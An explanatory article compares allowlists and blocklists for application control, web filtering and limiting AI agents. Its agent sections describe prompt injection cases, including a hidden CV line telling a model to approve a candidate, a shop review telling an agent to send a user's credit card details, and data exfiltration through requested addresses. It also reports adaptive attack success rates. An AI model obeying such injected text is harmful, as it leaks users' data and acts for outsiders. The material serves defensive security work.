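# Allowlists and Blocklists as Limits on Where AI Agents May Act

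## What allowlists and blocklists are, and how to compare them

A computer system with an allowlist permits only the things on the list, while one with a blocklist permits everything except the things on the list. The older terms are "whitelist" for allowlist and "blacklist" for blocklist, and some recent texts use "denylist" for blocklist. The entries can be websites, programs, e-mail addresses, network ports or typed commands. Administrators use both to control which programs run on office computers and which pages people can open. Developers now also use them to limit AI agents, which are AI models that act through tools such as a browser, a command line or web requests.

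The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) glossary defines an *allowlist* as "a documented list of specific elements that are allowed, per policy decision", and its definition of a blocklist differs only in replacing "allowed" with "blocked". Neither definition includes the main difference between the two lists, which is the default, meaning what happens to a request that matches no entry. Sedgewick, Souppaya and Scarfone (2015) include it in *Guide to Application Whitelisting*, where they write that antivirus software blocks known bad activity and permits the rest, while application control (rules that a computer enforces about which programs may run) permits known good activity and blocks the rest. The usual terms are default allow for permitting the rest and default deny for blocking it.

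A list of 200 websites can contain the only sites an agent can reach (default deny) or the only sites it can't reach (default allow). A site that went online this morning, which nobody has judged yet, is blocked under default deny and reachable under default allow.

Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder gave the classic argument for default deny in 1975, in a set of eight design principles for protecting information in computers. Their principle of fail-safe defaults, which they credited to a suggestion E. Glaser made in 1965, is to start from no access and specify when the system grants it. They argued that this is safer because the designers of a large system will give some objects too little thought. They also argued that it makes mistakes easier to detect, since a faulty mechanism for granting permission tends to refuse someone who should get in, which people notice quickly, while a faulty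 mechanism for excluding people tends to admit someone who should stay out, which may go unnoticed in normal use.

This argument concerns how visible errors are and doesn't imply that an allowlist has fewer of them. It also applies better to missing entries than to bad ones, because an allowlist entry that is too broad or no longer needed can permit actions it shouldn't, and this is as hard to notice as a gap in a blocklist. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written jointly by six cyber security agencies from five countries, describes a version of this risk in which agents may gain access to resources or commands beyond their intended privilege when allowlists are incomplete or outdated. The guidance still recommends restricting agents to an allowlist of approved tools and versions, with blocklists as one of several additional guardrails.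 It also describes a default between refusing and permitting, in which an agent stops and refers uncertain cases to a human reviewer.

### One request through a check

Suppose an agent is comparing kettles for its user and asks to open a page of customer reviews on a shop's website. The request goes to an enforcement point, the piece of software that can actually stop it. This may be the browser, the operating system or an egress proxy, a checkpoint through which all of the agent's outgoing network traffic must pass. If the request can travel by some other route, the list has no effect on it. (A sentence in the agent's prompt telling it to stay on certain sites is not an enforcement point in this sense, because the model's own behaviour then decides whether the rule holds.)

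The enforcement point takes an identifier from the request, which for web traffic is often the host name, the part of the address that names the server. It then looks for a matching rule, which may list that exact host name or a pattern covering a group of host names. If it finds one, it applies that rule, and otherwise it applies the default.

The type of identifier a list uses determines how finely it can control access. The shop's product pages, its reviews and its form for posting a new review may all share one host name, so a list of host names has to permit all of them or none. A list of full addresses can separate them, but it needs many more entries. OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) describes a check on full addresses in ChatGPT. The agent may fetch an address automatically only if an independent web index has already recorded that exact address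 as public. Otherwise the agent tries a different site, or the user sees a warning before the agent opens the address.

For a program, the identifier might be the file's name, its location, its publisher's digital signature, or a hash (a short fingerprint computed from the file's contents). For a command, it is usually some or all of the command's text. These identifiers differ a good deal in strength. Sedgewick and colleagues advise against using a file name alone, since an attacker can give a malicious file the name of a common harmless one. But even a strong identifier only establishes which site or program this is, not what a stranger recently wrote on the page or what data the agent has put into an otherwise permitted request.

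### Agents and the text they read

An agent chooses its requests as it runs, whereas an ordinary program makes the requests its programmers wrote into it. The Australian Signals Directorate describes an agent as a system that combines a model, usually a large language model, with tools, outside data, memory and a way to plan, so that it can pursue loosely specified goals without continuous human intervention. The agencies strongly emphasize least privilege, the principle that a program or agent should have only the permissions it needs for its task. One reason is that people other than the user can influence how an agent uses its permissions.

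In prompt injection, an outsider places text in material an agent reads to make the agent follow the outsider's instructions. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, by David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiter's system that asks a model to score CVs. A candidate hides a line in the CV telling the model to approve it for interview, and the model may obey. Database software can keep instructions and data apart, so it never runs a customer's name as a command, but a language model receives everything as one run of text and predicts what comes next. David C thinks there may never be a complete cure, and prefers safeguards outside the model that limit what the system can do. Allowlists and blocklists are safeguards of this kind.

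Live web pages already contain text of this kind. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (2026) gives examples that include rules addressed to AI assistants that fill in job applications, and a request that any model reading the page email a complete copy of its prompt data and a limerick about cheese. Some look more like protests or jokes than attempts at theft.

Exfiltration is a form of data theft in which private data is sent to someone who should not have it. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, argues that an agent is exposed to it when the agent has access to private data, contact with untrusted content and a way to communicate with the outside. Requesting a web page is enough to meet the last condition, because the website receives the full address of every page a visitor requests and commonly logs it. OpenAI explains that if injected text causes an agent to request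 an address containing the user's private data, the attacker can read the data in the logs, and the user may never see the request.

OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) explains that an attacker generally needs a source, which is a way to influence the agent, and a sink, which is an action that becomes dangerous in the wrong context. A list of sites can restrict the source by keeping the agent away from hostile text, and the sink by keeping the user's data away from hostile destinations.

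It would do both well if every website had one author, but many have thousands. *Prismata* (Villa, Tan and colleagues, 2026) describes a shopping site whose pages mix the shop's own menus and purchase buttons with customers' reviews and outside advertisements. Alice asks her agent to order the best-reviewed bow, but Eve has posted a review containing instructions for the agent to reply with Alice's credit card details. The shop is legitimate and did nothing wrong, so anyone compiling an allowlist for shopping would have good reason to include it.

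Reviews, comments and forum posts are usually called user-generated content, meaning material on a site written by its users or other outsiders rather than its owner. *Untrusted Content Masking for Web Agents with Security Guarantees* (Nikolić, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) uses a slightly broader category for security purposes. It treats content as untrusted if the page's owner cannot vouch for it, including listings and feeds that the owner fetched from elsewhere. Such content is common. Villa and colleagues sampled more than 90,000 pieces of untrusted content from over 1,500 of the most visited websites. OpenAI recalls that an early prompt injection could be as simple as editing a Wikipedia article, and many people would readily put Wikipedia on an allowlist.

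### Four measures

The most obvious measure of a list is how many harmful items it lets through. Blocklists do badly by this measure when the threat is new, because someone has to identify a harmful site or program before anyone can add it to the list.

The next measure is the number of needed items refused. Refusing something harmless or needed is called overblocking, and for an agent it means unfinished tasks. It can also damage security indirectly, because a control that refuses too much may end up letting more through. OpenAI warns that overly strict lists of sites produce frequent false alarms, which can train people to click through warnings without thinking.

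Both lists also take work to maintain. A blocklist needs a new entry when an attacker does something new, and an allowlist needs one when a user does. Sedgewick and colleagues tell organisations to expect to need dedicated staff for application control, depending on its scale, much as they would for an antivirus system. Nikolić and colleagues cite an estimate that half of all internet traffic goes to 3,000 domains, so a fairly short allowlist might cover much of web use. Covering the other half would take more work, and because the estimate measures traffic, it doesn't show how many of the sites a particular task needs are among the 3,000.

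The remaining measure is the harm still possible within what the list permits, which is different from harmful items let through. When a blocklist misses a hostile site, its maintainers would have added the site had they known about it. Eve's review, however, reaches Alice's agent through a site that the list's maintainers knew about and meant to permit. Updating the list can't prevent that harm unless the maintainers stop permitting the site, and a log of refused requests won't record it.

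### A worked example with invented numbers

The figures in this example are invented. An agent makes 1,000 requests that its tasks need. Injected text also causes it to make 10 hostile requests, each of which would send private data to an attacker. The blocklist covers 80% of hostile destinations and, for simplicity, no needed ones. The allowlist covers 95% of needed destinations. Requests are spread evenly over destinations.

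| Situation | Needed requests refused (of 1,000) | Hostile requests let through (of 10) |
|---|---|---|
| Blocklist, attacker ignorant of the list | 0 | 2 |
| Allowlist, attacker ignorant of the list | 50 | 0 |
| Blocklist, attacker picks an unlisted destination | 0 | 10 |
| Allowlist, attacker finds a listed site that accepts strangers' content | 50 | up to 10 |

With an ignorant attacker, the choice depends on how much harm each kind of error does. The allowlist refuses 50 needed requests to stop 2 hostile ones that the blocklist would have missed, so it is the better choice if one hostile request does more damage than 25 refusals. That is very likely the case for an agent with access to a bank account, but probably not for one that reads public weather pages.

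The other two rows show what happens when the attacker can choose a destination after learning the list. The blocklist's 80% was an average over hostile destinations, so it predicts the outcome only if the attacker picks among them at random. An attacker who has seen the list will use one of the missing 20% or set up a new site, and all 10 requests get through. The allowlist's perfect score lasts only until the attacker finds a listed site where a stranger can collect what the agent sends, perhaps as a comment or a message. Then all 10 requests may get through, while the 50 refusals remain unchanged.

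It is reasonable to assume that attackers will learn the list. *One Goal, Many Commands* (2026), a study of command blocklists for agents, assumes that the attacker knows the full list, on the grounds that developers often store such lists alongside a project's source code. Similarly, one of Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 principles was that a protection mechanism should not depend on attackers' ignorance of it.

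Researchers who test models' own resistance to prompt injection have found the same problem with averages. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) reports on two defences that mark or repeat parts of the prompt. On a fixed set of attacks, the attack success rate (the share of attempts that reach the attacker's goal) was as low as 1%. Once the attack could adapt to the defence, the rate rose above 95% for both. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, reports in *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* that attacks developed for a specific model from October 2024 raised the success rate from 11% to 81%. Models have improved a great deal since, but Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026) found in *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* that even models that resist known attacks almost completely still fail against a strong attacker that adapts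 to them.

Attackers are also more likely to succeed if they can try repeatedly. When CAISI tried each attack 25 times on five malicious tasks, the average success rate rose from 57% to 80%. If every task had an independent 57% chance of success on each try, at least one of the 25 tries would almost always have succeeded. So some tasks must have been much harder than average and others easier, and an attacker can focus on the easy ones.

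The two lists still differ against an attacker who knows them. The attacker can always get around a blocklist by setting up a new site. Getting around an allowlist requires a usable site among its entries, and a short list may contain none. In the invented example, suppose that one hostile request does as much harm as 25 refusals, and that the attacker has some chance of finding a usable listed site. The total harm under the blocklist is then equal to 250 refusals. Under the allowlist it is 50 plus 250 multiplied by that chance, so the allowlist remains the better choice as long as the chance is below 80%.

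In an experiment in *Silent Egress* (2026), an allowlist of domains blocked 100% of the traffic that an agent tried to send to clearly external attacker domains. According to the paper, deployment is more complicated in practice because an attacker can route the data through a compromised legitimate domain.

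## Allowlists and antivirus blocklists on computers

Antivirus software gives most office computers a blocklist, and some organisations add an allowlist through application control. Both try to stop malicious software (malware) from running. Gates, Li and colleagues observe in *CodeShield* (2012) that early in most malware attacks, a new program file arrives on the computer and the attacker gains control by running it. A check at that point can stop many different attacks if it can tell the new file apart from the programs people need.

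### How application control recognises a program

Under application control, the operating system checks each program file against a set of rules before running it. In *Implementing application control* (2025), the Australian Signals Directorate (ASD) says that neither a portal that offers approved programs nor a web filter that stops people downloading other programs counts as application control. With either one, the computer can still run an unapproved file that arrives another way, such as on a USB stick. ASD also wants the rules to cover software libraries, scripts, installers and drivers (the components through which the operating system controls hardware).

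The rules can use several properties of a file. The table follows the assessment by Sedgewick and colleagues.

| What the rule matches | Main weakness | When the list needs a new entry |
|---|---|---|
| Folder (path) | Permits any file that someone manages to put in the folder | Rarely, because updates usually go to the same folder |
| File name | An attacker can reuse the name of a permitted program | Rarely |
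| Publisher's digital signature | Permits everything the publisher has signed, including old versions with known flaws, and can't cover unsigned files | When there is a new publisher, or a publisher changes its signing key |
| Hash of the file's contents | Permits old versions with known flaws until someone removes their hashes | Whenever an update changes the file |

A path rule takes little work because one entry can permit everything in the folder where Windows keeps installed programs, and it still applies after those programs update. The rule is fairly strong if only administrators can add files to the folder, but if ordinary users can too, a malicious file that ends up there will also run. Microsoft (2016) warned that installing an application can create new folders that users can write to, so administrators have to keep checking for them.

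A hash rule identifies a file by its exact contents, whatever its name or location, so an attacker can't pass off a different file as the permitted one. However, every security update changes the contents and therefore the hash. If a web browser updates every month, a path or publisher rule usually needs no changes, but administrators using a hash rule have to add each new version's hash before the update arrives, or the browser will stop working. They then have to delete the old hash, or an attacker may be able to run the old version, with the flaws the update fixed.

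Publisher rules keep working after updates because the publisher signs each version with the same key. But a large publisher makes many programs, and an organisation may want to allow only a few of them. ASD therefore asks for rules that combine the publisher's name with the product's name. It also accepts hash rules, and path rules if file permissions protect the folders, but it rejects rules based on file names. Sedgewick and colleagues consider signatures combined with hashes the most accurate option, though they warn that the upkeep can be a significant burden.

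Many products reduce this burden by letting something other than an administrator add entries. For example, an organisation can make its update software a trusted updater, so that every file the software installs goes onto the allowlist automatically. This prevents many mistaken refusals after updates, but an attacker who takes over the updater can also add entries.

### From audit mode to enforcement

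An organisation can get its first allowlist from a vendor that keeps records of known good programs, or build one by scanning a computer that has all the approved software. Sedgewick and colleagues want the scan to use a freshly installed computer that nobody has worked on, because any malware on a used one could end up on the allowlist.

Most products have an audit mode, which lets unlisted programs run but logs them so that administrators can see what they forgot to include. Sedgewick and colleagues recommend installing updates during this stage to see how the product reacts, and suggest that a product may be unsuitable if staff have to switch it off to install security updates. In its summary of the guide, NIST describes a second round of monitoring after administrators have fixed the problems, followed by gradual enforcement.

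Audit mode logs programs but doesn't block them, so an organisation that never moves beyond it isn't restricting what can run. A short audit also misses programs that people rarely use. If the finance department opens a program only at the end of the tax year, a month of logs from the autumn won't include it, and the organisation will discover the omission when someone urgently needs the program.

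Application control software can enforce its lists in three ways. The strictest setting refuses every program that isn't on the allowlist. A milder one asks the user or an administrator to decide about each program that is on neither an allowlist nor a blocklist. The third refuses only programs on a blocklist and runs everything else. The same product can therefore have default deny on one computer and default allow on another, so an organisation that has bought application control isn't necessarily using default deny.

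Sedgewick and colleagues advise starting on a few computers, partly because one mistake in the list is likely to cause the same problem on many machines. They also mention that users may find and disable the software, which is one reason to check later that it is still working.

Grilli (2017), writing on a mailing list for university security staff, described the audit stage at Penn State. The conditions were favourable because there were fewer than 100 computers, all staff used a standard installation from which Grilli could generate the list, and staff had no rights to install software themselves. After a few weeks, the audit had shown few problems with legitimate programs. Grilli still thought the team might abandon the project if it became too much to manage, and expected a campus-wide version to need considerably more trained support staff.

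### Why signature-based antivirus falls behind

Traditional antivirus software relies on signatures, which here means patterns that match malware the vendor has already seen, not publishers' digital signatures. New malware can run until the vendor obtains a copy, writes a signature for it and sends that signature to customers.

Keeping these lists current means tracking a great many files. For *Survivalism* (2021), Barr-Smith, Ugarte-Pedrero and colleagues collected 1.5 million distinct Windows program files over six days in December 2019 from VirusTotal, a service that scans submitted files with many antivirus products. They selected 237,288 for a more varied sample, so that families of malware that produce many variants of themselves would not dominate. Two such variants can behave the same way but have different contents.

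Changing a single byte of a file changes its hash, so an attacker can get past a hash-based blocklist by making a trivial change to the malware. A hash-based allowlist still blocks the altered malware, because neither the original hash nor the new one is on the list. Allowlists run into trouble when legitimate publishers change their own programs, but administrators can usually find out about these changes in advance.

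Antivirus vendors responded to the large number of malware variants with heuristics, rules that judge a program by what it does or how suspicious it looks. Heuristics can catch malware that nobody has seen before, but they also produce false alarms. Modern antivirus products combine heuristics with signatures, so they are no longer pure blocklists, but they still permit whatever they don't recognise as bad. ASD treats antivirus software based on heuristics and reputation as a separate measure from signature-based antivirus. SecurityBrief Australia, a trade publication, reports that ASD rates the effectiveness of antivirus as "Limited", and attributes the rating to antivirus software's dependence on a list of malware that vendors already know.

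Even so, ASD tells organisations that adopt application control to keep their antivirus software. This makes sense because an allowlist cannot detect that a program someone approved in good faith was malicious all along, whereas an antivirus vendor may learn this from other customers.

### Evidence that application control works

Sedgewick and colleagues write that application control can be significantly more effective than conventional antivirus against unknown malware, but they base this on how the two work, not on measurements. The best-known official endorsement comes from Australia, where ASD's *Strategies to mitigate cybersecurity incidents* gives application control its highest effectiveness rating, "Essential". It also rates the upfront cost as high, and the maintenance cost and likely user resistance as medium.

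ASD says its guidance draws on its experience of responding to incidents, assessing vulnerabilities and testing government bodies' defences with authorised attacks. This experience shows the agency how real attackers get in and which defences would have hindered them. But the resulting ranking is an expert judgement rather than an experimental result.

In *‘Top 4’ strategies to mitigate targeted cyber intrusions*, ASD assesses that four measures together will mitigate at least 85% of the intrusion techniques its operations centre responds to. The measures are application control, updating applications, updating operating systems and restricting administrator accounts. The 85% figure doesn't show how much application control contributes by itself. It also counts techniques, and attackers use some techniques far more often than others, so the share of actual intrusions that the measures would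 prevent could be very different.

In *Prevention of Ransomware Execution in Enterprise Environment on Windows OS* (2018), Turaev, Zavarsky and Swar independently tested three application control products against several modern types of ransomware, which is malware that typically locks a victim's files and demands payment. They used ransomware from real attacks and ran the tests on virtual machines with business editions of Windows. They concluded that the products were effective and promising.

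This result is encouraging but not very surprising, because antivirus software has to recognise ransomware as malicious, while an allowlist only has to check whether the file is listed. A test with unlisted files mainly confirms that a product enforces its rules. Testing what an attacker can do using only the listed programs would be more informative.

### Misuse of permitted programs

Windows comes with tools for copying files, changing settings, scheduling tasks and running scripts. Administrators need them, so allowlists usually permit them. An attacker who can run these tools and choose what they do may not need to bring a new program. Security specialists call attacking a system with its own tools "living off the land".

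Application control is limited because its rules identify which program is about to run, while the harm depends on what that program will do. This is clearest with script interpreters, which carry out whatever instructions a script contains. Many products can check scripts as well as programs, but Sedgewick and colleagues found in 2015 that some could only permit or block a whole class of scripts. Most products also checked only files in storage, so they would miss an attack that altered a permitted program in memory after it had started. Prompt updates are therefore important even on a computer with a strict allowlist. CERT NZ's *Enable application control*, guidance from New Zealand's computer emergency response team, warns that a permitted application with a vulnerability is an easy path for an attacker.

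Barr-Smith and colleagues measured how often Windows malware uses legitimate tools. They gathered 31.8 million samples and obtained about 16 million reports on what samples did in a test environment. They counted a sample if it started at least one such tool for a purpose they could identify, such as changing a setting, stopping another program or running further code.

| Type of software | Share using legitimate tools in this way |
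|---|---|
| Ordinary criminal malware, average across datasets | 9.41% |
| Malware from advanced persistent threat (APT) groups | 26.26% |
| Harmless programs | 2.05% |

APT groups are skilled and patient attackers, many of whom work for states. Their higher figure suggests that the attackers with the most reason to avoid detection rely more on tools already on the computer. It may also be impossible to prevent most of this abuse by repairing the tools, because less than 2% of the measured uses exploited an unintended side effect. In the rest, the tools worked as Microsoft or another publisher designed them to.

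Strict application control would have refused nearly all of the malware samples before they could start any other tool, because the samples were themselves program files. The 9.41% figure therefore doesn't measure the share of malware that gets past an allowlist. An allowlist is more exposed to attacks that involve no new program file, such as when someone logs in with a stolen password and types commands. According to the paper, many attackers who use these tools work this way, but the study left such attacks out because representative data would be hard to get. The study shows that attackers know how to use permitted programs, but not how often they succeed against application control.

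Barr-Smith and colleagues also tested whether antivirus software would detect attacks that use a legitimate Windows tool to start malicious code. They tried six such attacks against each of ten popular products, which detected 4 of the 60 attempts. The researchers sent the vendors their results and repeated the tests nine months after the first round, when the products detected 25 of the 60. They then changed the malicious code in the detected attacks without changing how it used the Windows tool, and 19 of the 25 succeeded again. In those 19 cases, the vendors seem to have added the sample to their blocklist without blocking the method. The products have had years to improve since then, but the experiment illustrates how a blocklist can appear to fix a problem.

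Some vendors told the researchers that stricter rules would cause too many false alarms. The rate at which harmless programs use these tools makes this plausible. Suppose a company's computers run 1,000 harmless programs for every malicious one (an invented ratio), and an antivirus rule flags any program that uses these tools. At the study's rates, a million harmless programs would produce 20,500 alarms, and the accompanying 1,000 malicious ones would produce 94. That is about 218 false alarms for each real one, even though malware uses the tools more than four times as often as harmless software does.

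### A blocklist inside the allowlist

Microsoft recommends that organisations block some of its own Windows programs unless they have a good reason to permit them. It publishes block rules for these programs for use with Windows application control, now called App Control for Business. ASD tells organisations to apply the rules because most allowlists approve these programs by default. ASD also recommends Microsoft's blocklist of drivers with known vulnerabilities. Barr-Smith and colleagues mention ransomware that gained more privileges by using a flawed driver with a valid digital signature. A publisher rule might well have permitted that driver.

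These blocklists are needed because the entries in a practical allowlist are broad. ASD's guidance includes sample path rules for AppLocker, an older Windows tool for application control. The rules permit every ordinary program in the Windows folder except those in 5 listed locations, and every script except those in 11, presumably because ordinary users can save files in these places. Permitting the folder and then listing exceptions is easier than approving files one by one and leaving out the dangerous ones, because Windows has thousands of files and updates change them constantly.

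A blocklist is much easier to maintain here than in antivirus software because it only has to cover programs that the allowlist already permits, and attackers can't add to these at will. Antivirus vendors have to deal with any file that anyone may write. But the smaller blocklist is still default allow for the programs it covers, and people keep finding new ways to misuse old programs. Barr-Smith and colleagues documented two Windows programs that were missing from a public catalogue of such tools. Blocking a tool may also disrupt the work of administrators who use it every day, so an organisation has to decide about each one. Lists of permitted commands for coding agents have the same problem, as do lists of permitted websites when a site on the list can carry an attacker's text.

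### How many organisations manage it

Australia publishes regular figures on how many of its government bodies have reached a given standard of application control. ASD groups its basic measures into the Essential Eight and gives organisations a maturity level from 0 to 3 for each. Since July 2022, the main group of federal bodies has had to reach at least level 2 on all eight. ASD's *The Commonwealth Cyber Security Posture in 2025* (2025) shows these shares of surveyed bodies at level 2 or above for application control:

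| Financial year | Share at level 2 or above |
|---|---|
| 2022–23 | 57% |
| 2023–24 | 36% |
| 2024–25 | 48% |

In November 2023, ASD moved Microsoft's application blocklist from the level 3 requirements to the level 2 requirements and put more emphasis on reviewing the rules every year. Bodies that didn't meet the new requirements lost their level, so the fall in 2023–24 doesn't mean that organisations switched their allowlists off. The drop of 21 percentage points suggests that many government bodies had an allowlist that met the previous standard but hadn't blocked the misused Windows programs it allowed, or weren't reviewing their rules.

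The bodies reported these figures themselves, and a body could count a different control if it gave equivalent protection. Almost all (94%) took part in the 2025 survey. The level 2 requirement applied to 101 of the 180 that answered, so the 48% isn't a compliance rate. Application control still looks harder than some other measures, since 81% of bodies had reached level 2 for restricting macros, which are small programs inside Office documents. Old technology is part of the difficulty, and 59% of bodies said it had affected their ability to carry out the Essential Eight in general. ASD's next report is due by the end of 2026.

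New Zealand's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC NZ) is more willing to accept a substitute. Its *Critical Controls* sets out six steps to full application control, but also offers a lower-effort option, software that watches for malicious activity on a computer and blocks it. The agency says this may not protect quite as well but can still achieve a lot. This is probably good advice for an organisation that would otherwise leave its allowlist in audit mode forever.

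### Upkeep and the people who do it

Others on the mailing list where Grilli wrote had less success. Stoops (2017), at Ashland University, reported that staff there had looked at several application control tools and decided against them "because of the management problem". Stoops was replying to Chad Tracy of Colby College, which had licences for 300 computers but had only got the software working on about 70. These are anecdotes from people who happened to answer an e-mail, so they can't be used to judge how common such failures are. They do show that the expected work of managing a list can put an organisation off, and that an organisation may have the software running on far fewer computers than it has licences for.

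Universities have staff who can maintain a list, but Sedgewick and colleagues judged application control generally infeasible for home and small-office computers because nobody manages them centrally. *CodeShield* was an attempt to solve this problem by giving each person their own allowlist. It was designed to block all foreign code that the user hadn't asked for, and it obtained security decisions from the user through a new kind of interaction. Gates and colleagues had 38 people run it on their own laptops for six weeks and concluded that the results supported its usability.

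Six weeks of normal use is a fairly realistic test of whether people will tolerate such a system, but a weak test of its security, because few of the 38 laptops are likely to encounter serious malware in that time. A personal allowlist also depends on its owner refusing to approve malicious programs, and an attacker who can persuade someone to install a fake video player can perhaps persuade them to approve it too.

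Allowlists take the least work to maintain on computers whose software rarely changes. For this reason, *Guidelines for Application Whitelisting in Industrial Control Systems*, from the US Department of Homeland Security's NCCIC, calls some of the database servers and operator screens in industrial plants ideal candidates. Sedgewick and colleagues agree that such systems can be easier to cover than ordinary office computers, but they want careful testing first, since wrongly blocking a program could interrupt a process that has to keep running. An AI agent that runs the same few programs every day would also need few changes to its allowlist, while a coding agent that installs new software for each project would need new entries about as often as a programmer's laptop.

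## Blocklists of web addresses

Most people browse the web under default allow, with a blocklist of dangerous addresses built into their browser. Like antivirus signatures, these lists lag behind new threats, and many malicious sites are online for only a few hours.

The term "web blocklist" covers two products. One is a list of known malicious addresses. The most widespread of these lists are Google Safe Browsing, which Chrome, Safari and Firefox use, and Microsoft Defender SmartScreen, which Edge uses. *ReDence* (Kaur, Horáček et al., 2026) puts these browsers' combined share of browser use at 93%. The other product is the commercial category filter, which sorts ordinary sites by subject, such as gambling or social media, so that a school or employer can choose which subjects to block.

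People can check whether a page is dangerous, but the answer usually stops mattering once the page disappears, so lists of malicious addresses tend to miss dangerous pages. Category filters rely on judgements about what a site is about. These judgements may stay correct for years, but people can reasonably dispute them, so the filters often block too much.

### From a new phishing page to a browser warning

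In phishing, a criminal imitates a trusted organisation, such as a bank or shop, to get people to hand over passwords or card details. In *Sunrise to Sunset*, Oest, Zhang and colleagues (2020) timed the stages of these attacks with the help of a large financial services company that phishers often imitate. Many phishing pages load images or scripts from the real company's servers or send victims on to its website, so the company's logs contained traces of visits to the fakes. They used logs from October 2018 to September 2019, covering 404,628 phishing addresses. They counted an attack as detected when its address appeared in a feed of known phishing pages.

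| Event | Average time relative to detection |
|---|---|
| First visit by a non-victim, probably the attacker testing the page | 9 hours 42 minutes before |
| First visit by a victim | 8 hours 44 minutes before |
| Browser warnings have made the attack less than half as effective | About 2 hours after |
| Browser warnings reach roughly their full effect | About 7 hours after |
| Last visit by a victim | 12 hours 26 minutes after |

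After testing the page, the attacker sends links to it, usually by e-mail. The blocklist's maintainers then have to discover the address, perhaps through a spam filter, a user's report or a public log of new security certificates. They then check the page, usually by sending a crawler (a program that opens pages automatically) and judging what it finds. If they add the address to the list, the new entry still has to reach each browser.

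Google shortened this last step in 2024. Until then, Chrome's standard protection first checked a copy of the list stored on the user's device, and updated that copy every 30 to 60 minutes. Google (2024) announced a real-time check instead, explaining that most unsafe sites now existed for less than 10 minutes. Such a site could appear and disappear between updates.

In the data that Oest and colleagues collected, 63% of victims had visited the page before anyone detected it, so browser warnings could have protected at most 37% of them, even if every later step had been instant. Faster discovery would therefore help much more than faster delivery. The delay in detection is also bad for an AI agent that opens links as soon as a message arrives, because it would often be among a page's first visitors, when the list is least likely to include the page.

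Attacks varied widely around these averages. The biggest 10% accounted for 89% of victims, and some stayed online for as long as nine months. A delay of a few hours can't explain that, so the most successful attackers must also have been good at avoiding recognition.

The method could detect only phishing pages that contacted the company's servers, which were about 39% of the known phishing host names imitating it. *7 Days Later* (Lee, Lim and colleagues, 2025) cites later research which found that most phishing sites don't rely on files from the company they imitate. The timeline may therefore be wrong for phishing in general, although unusually it records when victims arrived as well as when lists changed.

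### How many malicious sites the lists catch

Sheng and colleagues (2009) ran an early test of coverage in *An Empirical Analysis of Phishing Blacklists*. They checked 191 phishing sites that were less than 30 minutes old with eight anti-phishing toolbars, first immediately and then over the following hours. Speed already mattered a lot, since 63% of the phishing campaigns lasted less than two hours.

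Researchers who test blocklists on live phishing sites rarely know when a site went online. Pourmohamad, Wirsz and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Dive into Client-Side Anti-Phishing*, avoided this problem by setting up their own imitation phishing sites and monitoring for seven days whether Chrome blocked them. *PhishTime* used the same approach on a larger scale, with 2,862 harmless test sites over nine months. Test sites make blocking delays easy to measure, but they have no victims who might report them.

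Lee and colleagues instead used 286,237 real addresses from a feed run by the Anti-Phishing Working Group (APWG), an industry consortium. They revisited each page every 30 minutes and compared the addresses with Google's blocklist over five months.

In the most recent measurement, from October 2026, Kaur and colleagues built an AI system that investigates suspicious websites and ran it for 28 days on domains that had just received security certificates. It found 4,042 scam sites, which the researchers confirmed by hand. They immediately opened each site in browsers with four protection tools (Google Safe Browsing, SmartScreen, Malwarebytes Browser Guard and Norton Safe Web) and kept checking for a week.

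| Measurement | Sites | Early coverage | Later coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sheng and colleagues, 2009 | Phishing sites under 30 minutes old | Under 20% for most tools | 47–83% after 12 hours |
| Pourmohamad and colleagues, April 2023 | Test sites that showed every visitor the same page | 10% within an hour | 51% after seven days |
| Lee and colleagues, 2025 | Phishing addresses from an industry feed | Not measured | 18% at any time, Google only |
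| Kaur and colleagues, October 2026 | Scam sites of 17 kinds | 15–20% per tool | 31–46% per tool after seven days |

The first and last rows cover different kinds of site, so they are not evidence that blocklists have made no progress in 17 years. Only 934 of the 4,042 scam sites in 2026 were designed to steal passwords or other login details. The rest included fake shops, fraudulent investment schemes and invented job offers. Each tool recognised 37–50% of the login-stealing sites at the first check but only 7–11% of the others.

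The lists have probably improved at catching phishing, the threat they were built for. The size of the improvement is uncertain because the 2009 sites were all less than half an hour old, while some of the 2026 sites may have been online for days before the researchers' system reached them. The low figures for other scams are more worrying because the researchers tested with protection at its default level or higher. In Chrome, for example, they turned on enhanced protection mode.

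The gains over seven days also came partly from the researchers' reports of every site to all four services. The services confirmed that these reports had helped them identify 412 of the sites. *PhishLang* (2024) similarly found that Google's detection of one class of evasive phishing page rose from 35% to 73% after reports. Services may detect a much smaller share of malicious sites that nobody reports than these figures suggest.

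The 18% figure from Lee and colleagues may be too low, because they compared addresses with a downloaded copy of Google's list, which could lack sites that Chrome's real-time check would have caught. They also report that 84% of Google's listings came after the phishing page had gone. That share seems high, because Google took a median of 5.8 hours to list a site and the listed sites survived for a median of 7.9 hours. If the 84% figure is correct, Google listed only about 3% of all the addresses while their pages were still up.

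Using several lists helps, though less than the sum of their individual figures would suggest. In the October 2026 test, the best single tool recognised 20.1% of the scam sites at first, and all four together recognised 27.5%. Some lists also add sites much later than others. *Registration, Detection, and Deregistration* (2025) finds that one public list, Phishing.Database, added phishing domains a median of 64 days after APWG added the same domains.

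Pages that attack AI agents may be even harder for these lists to catch. Pourmohamad and colleagues found that Chrome's built-in phishing detector consistently failed to block phishing pages without a login form. A page carrying a prompt injection doesn't need a login form or have to deceive a human visitor, so people are unlikely to report it and a detector trained on phishing is unlikely to recognise it.

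### How malicious sites stay off the lists

Attackers can change addresses faster than maintainers list them. Lee and colleagues describe a campaign against Instagram users that changed the destination of its links nine times within 24 hours. After each change, a blocklist entry for the old destination no longer blocks the fake page, even if the page is identical.

Attackers also use redirects, which are addresses that send the visitor on to another address. A blocklist may contain either address, both or neither. Only 4% of the phishing e-mails that Oest and colleagues matched to pages contained the final page's address. In the data from Lee and colleagues, Google took an average of 131 hours to list addresses involving redirects, compared with 68 hours for ordinary ones.

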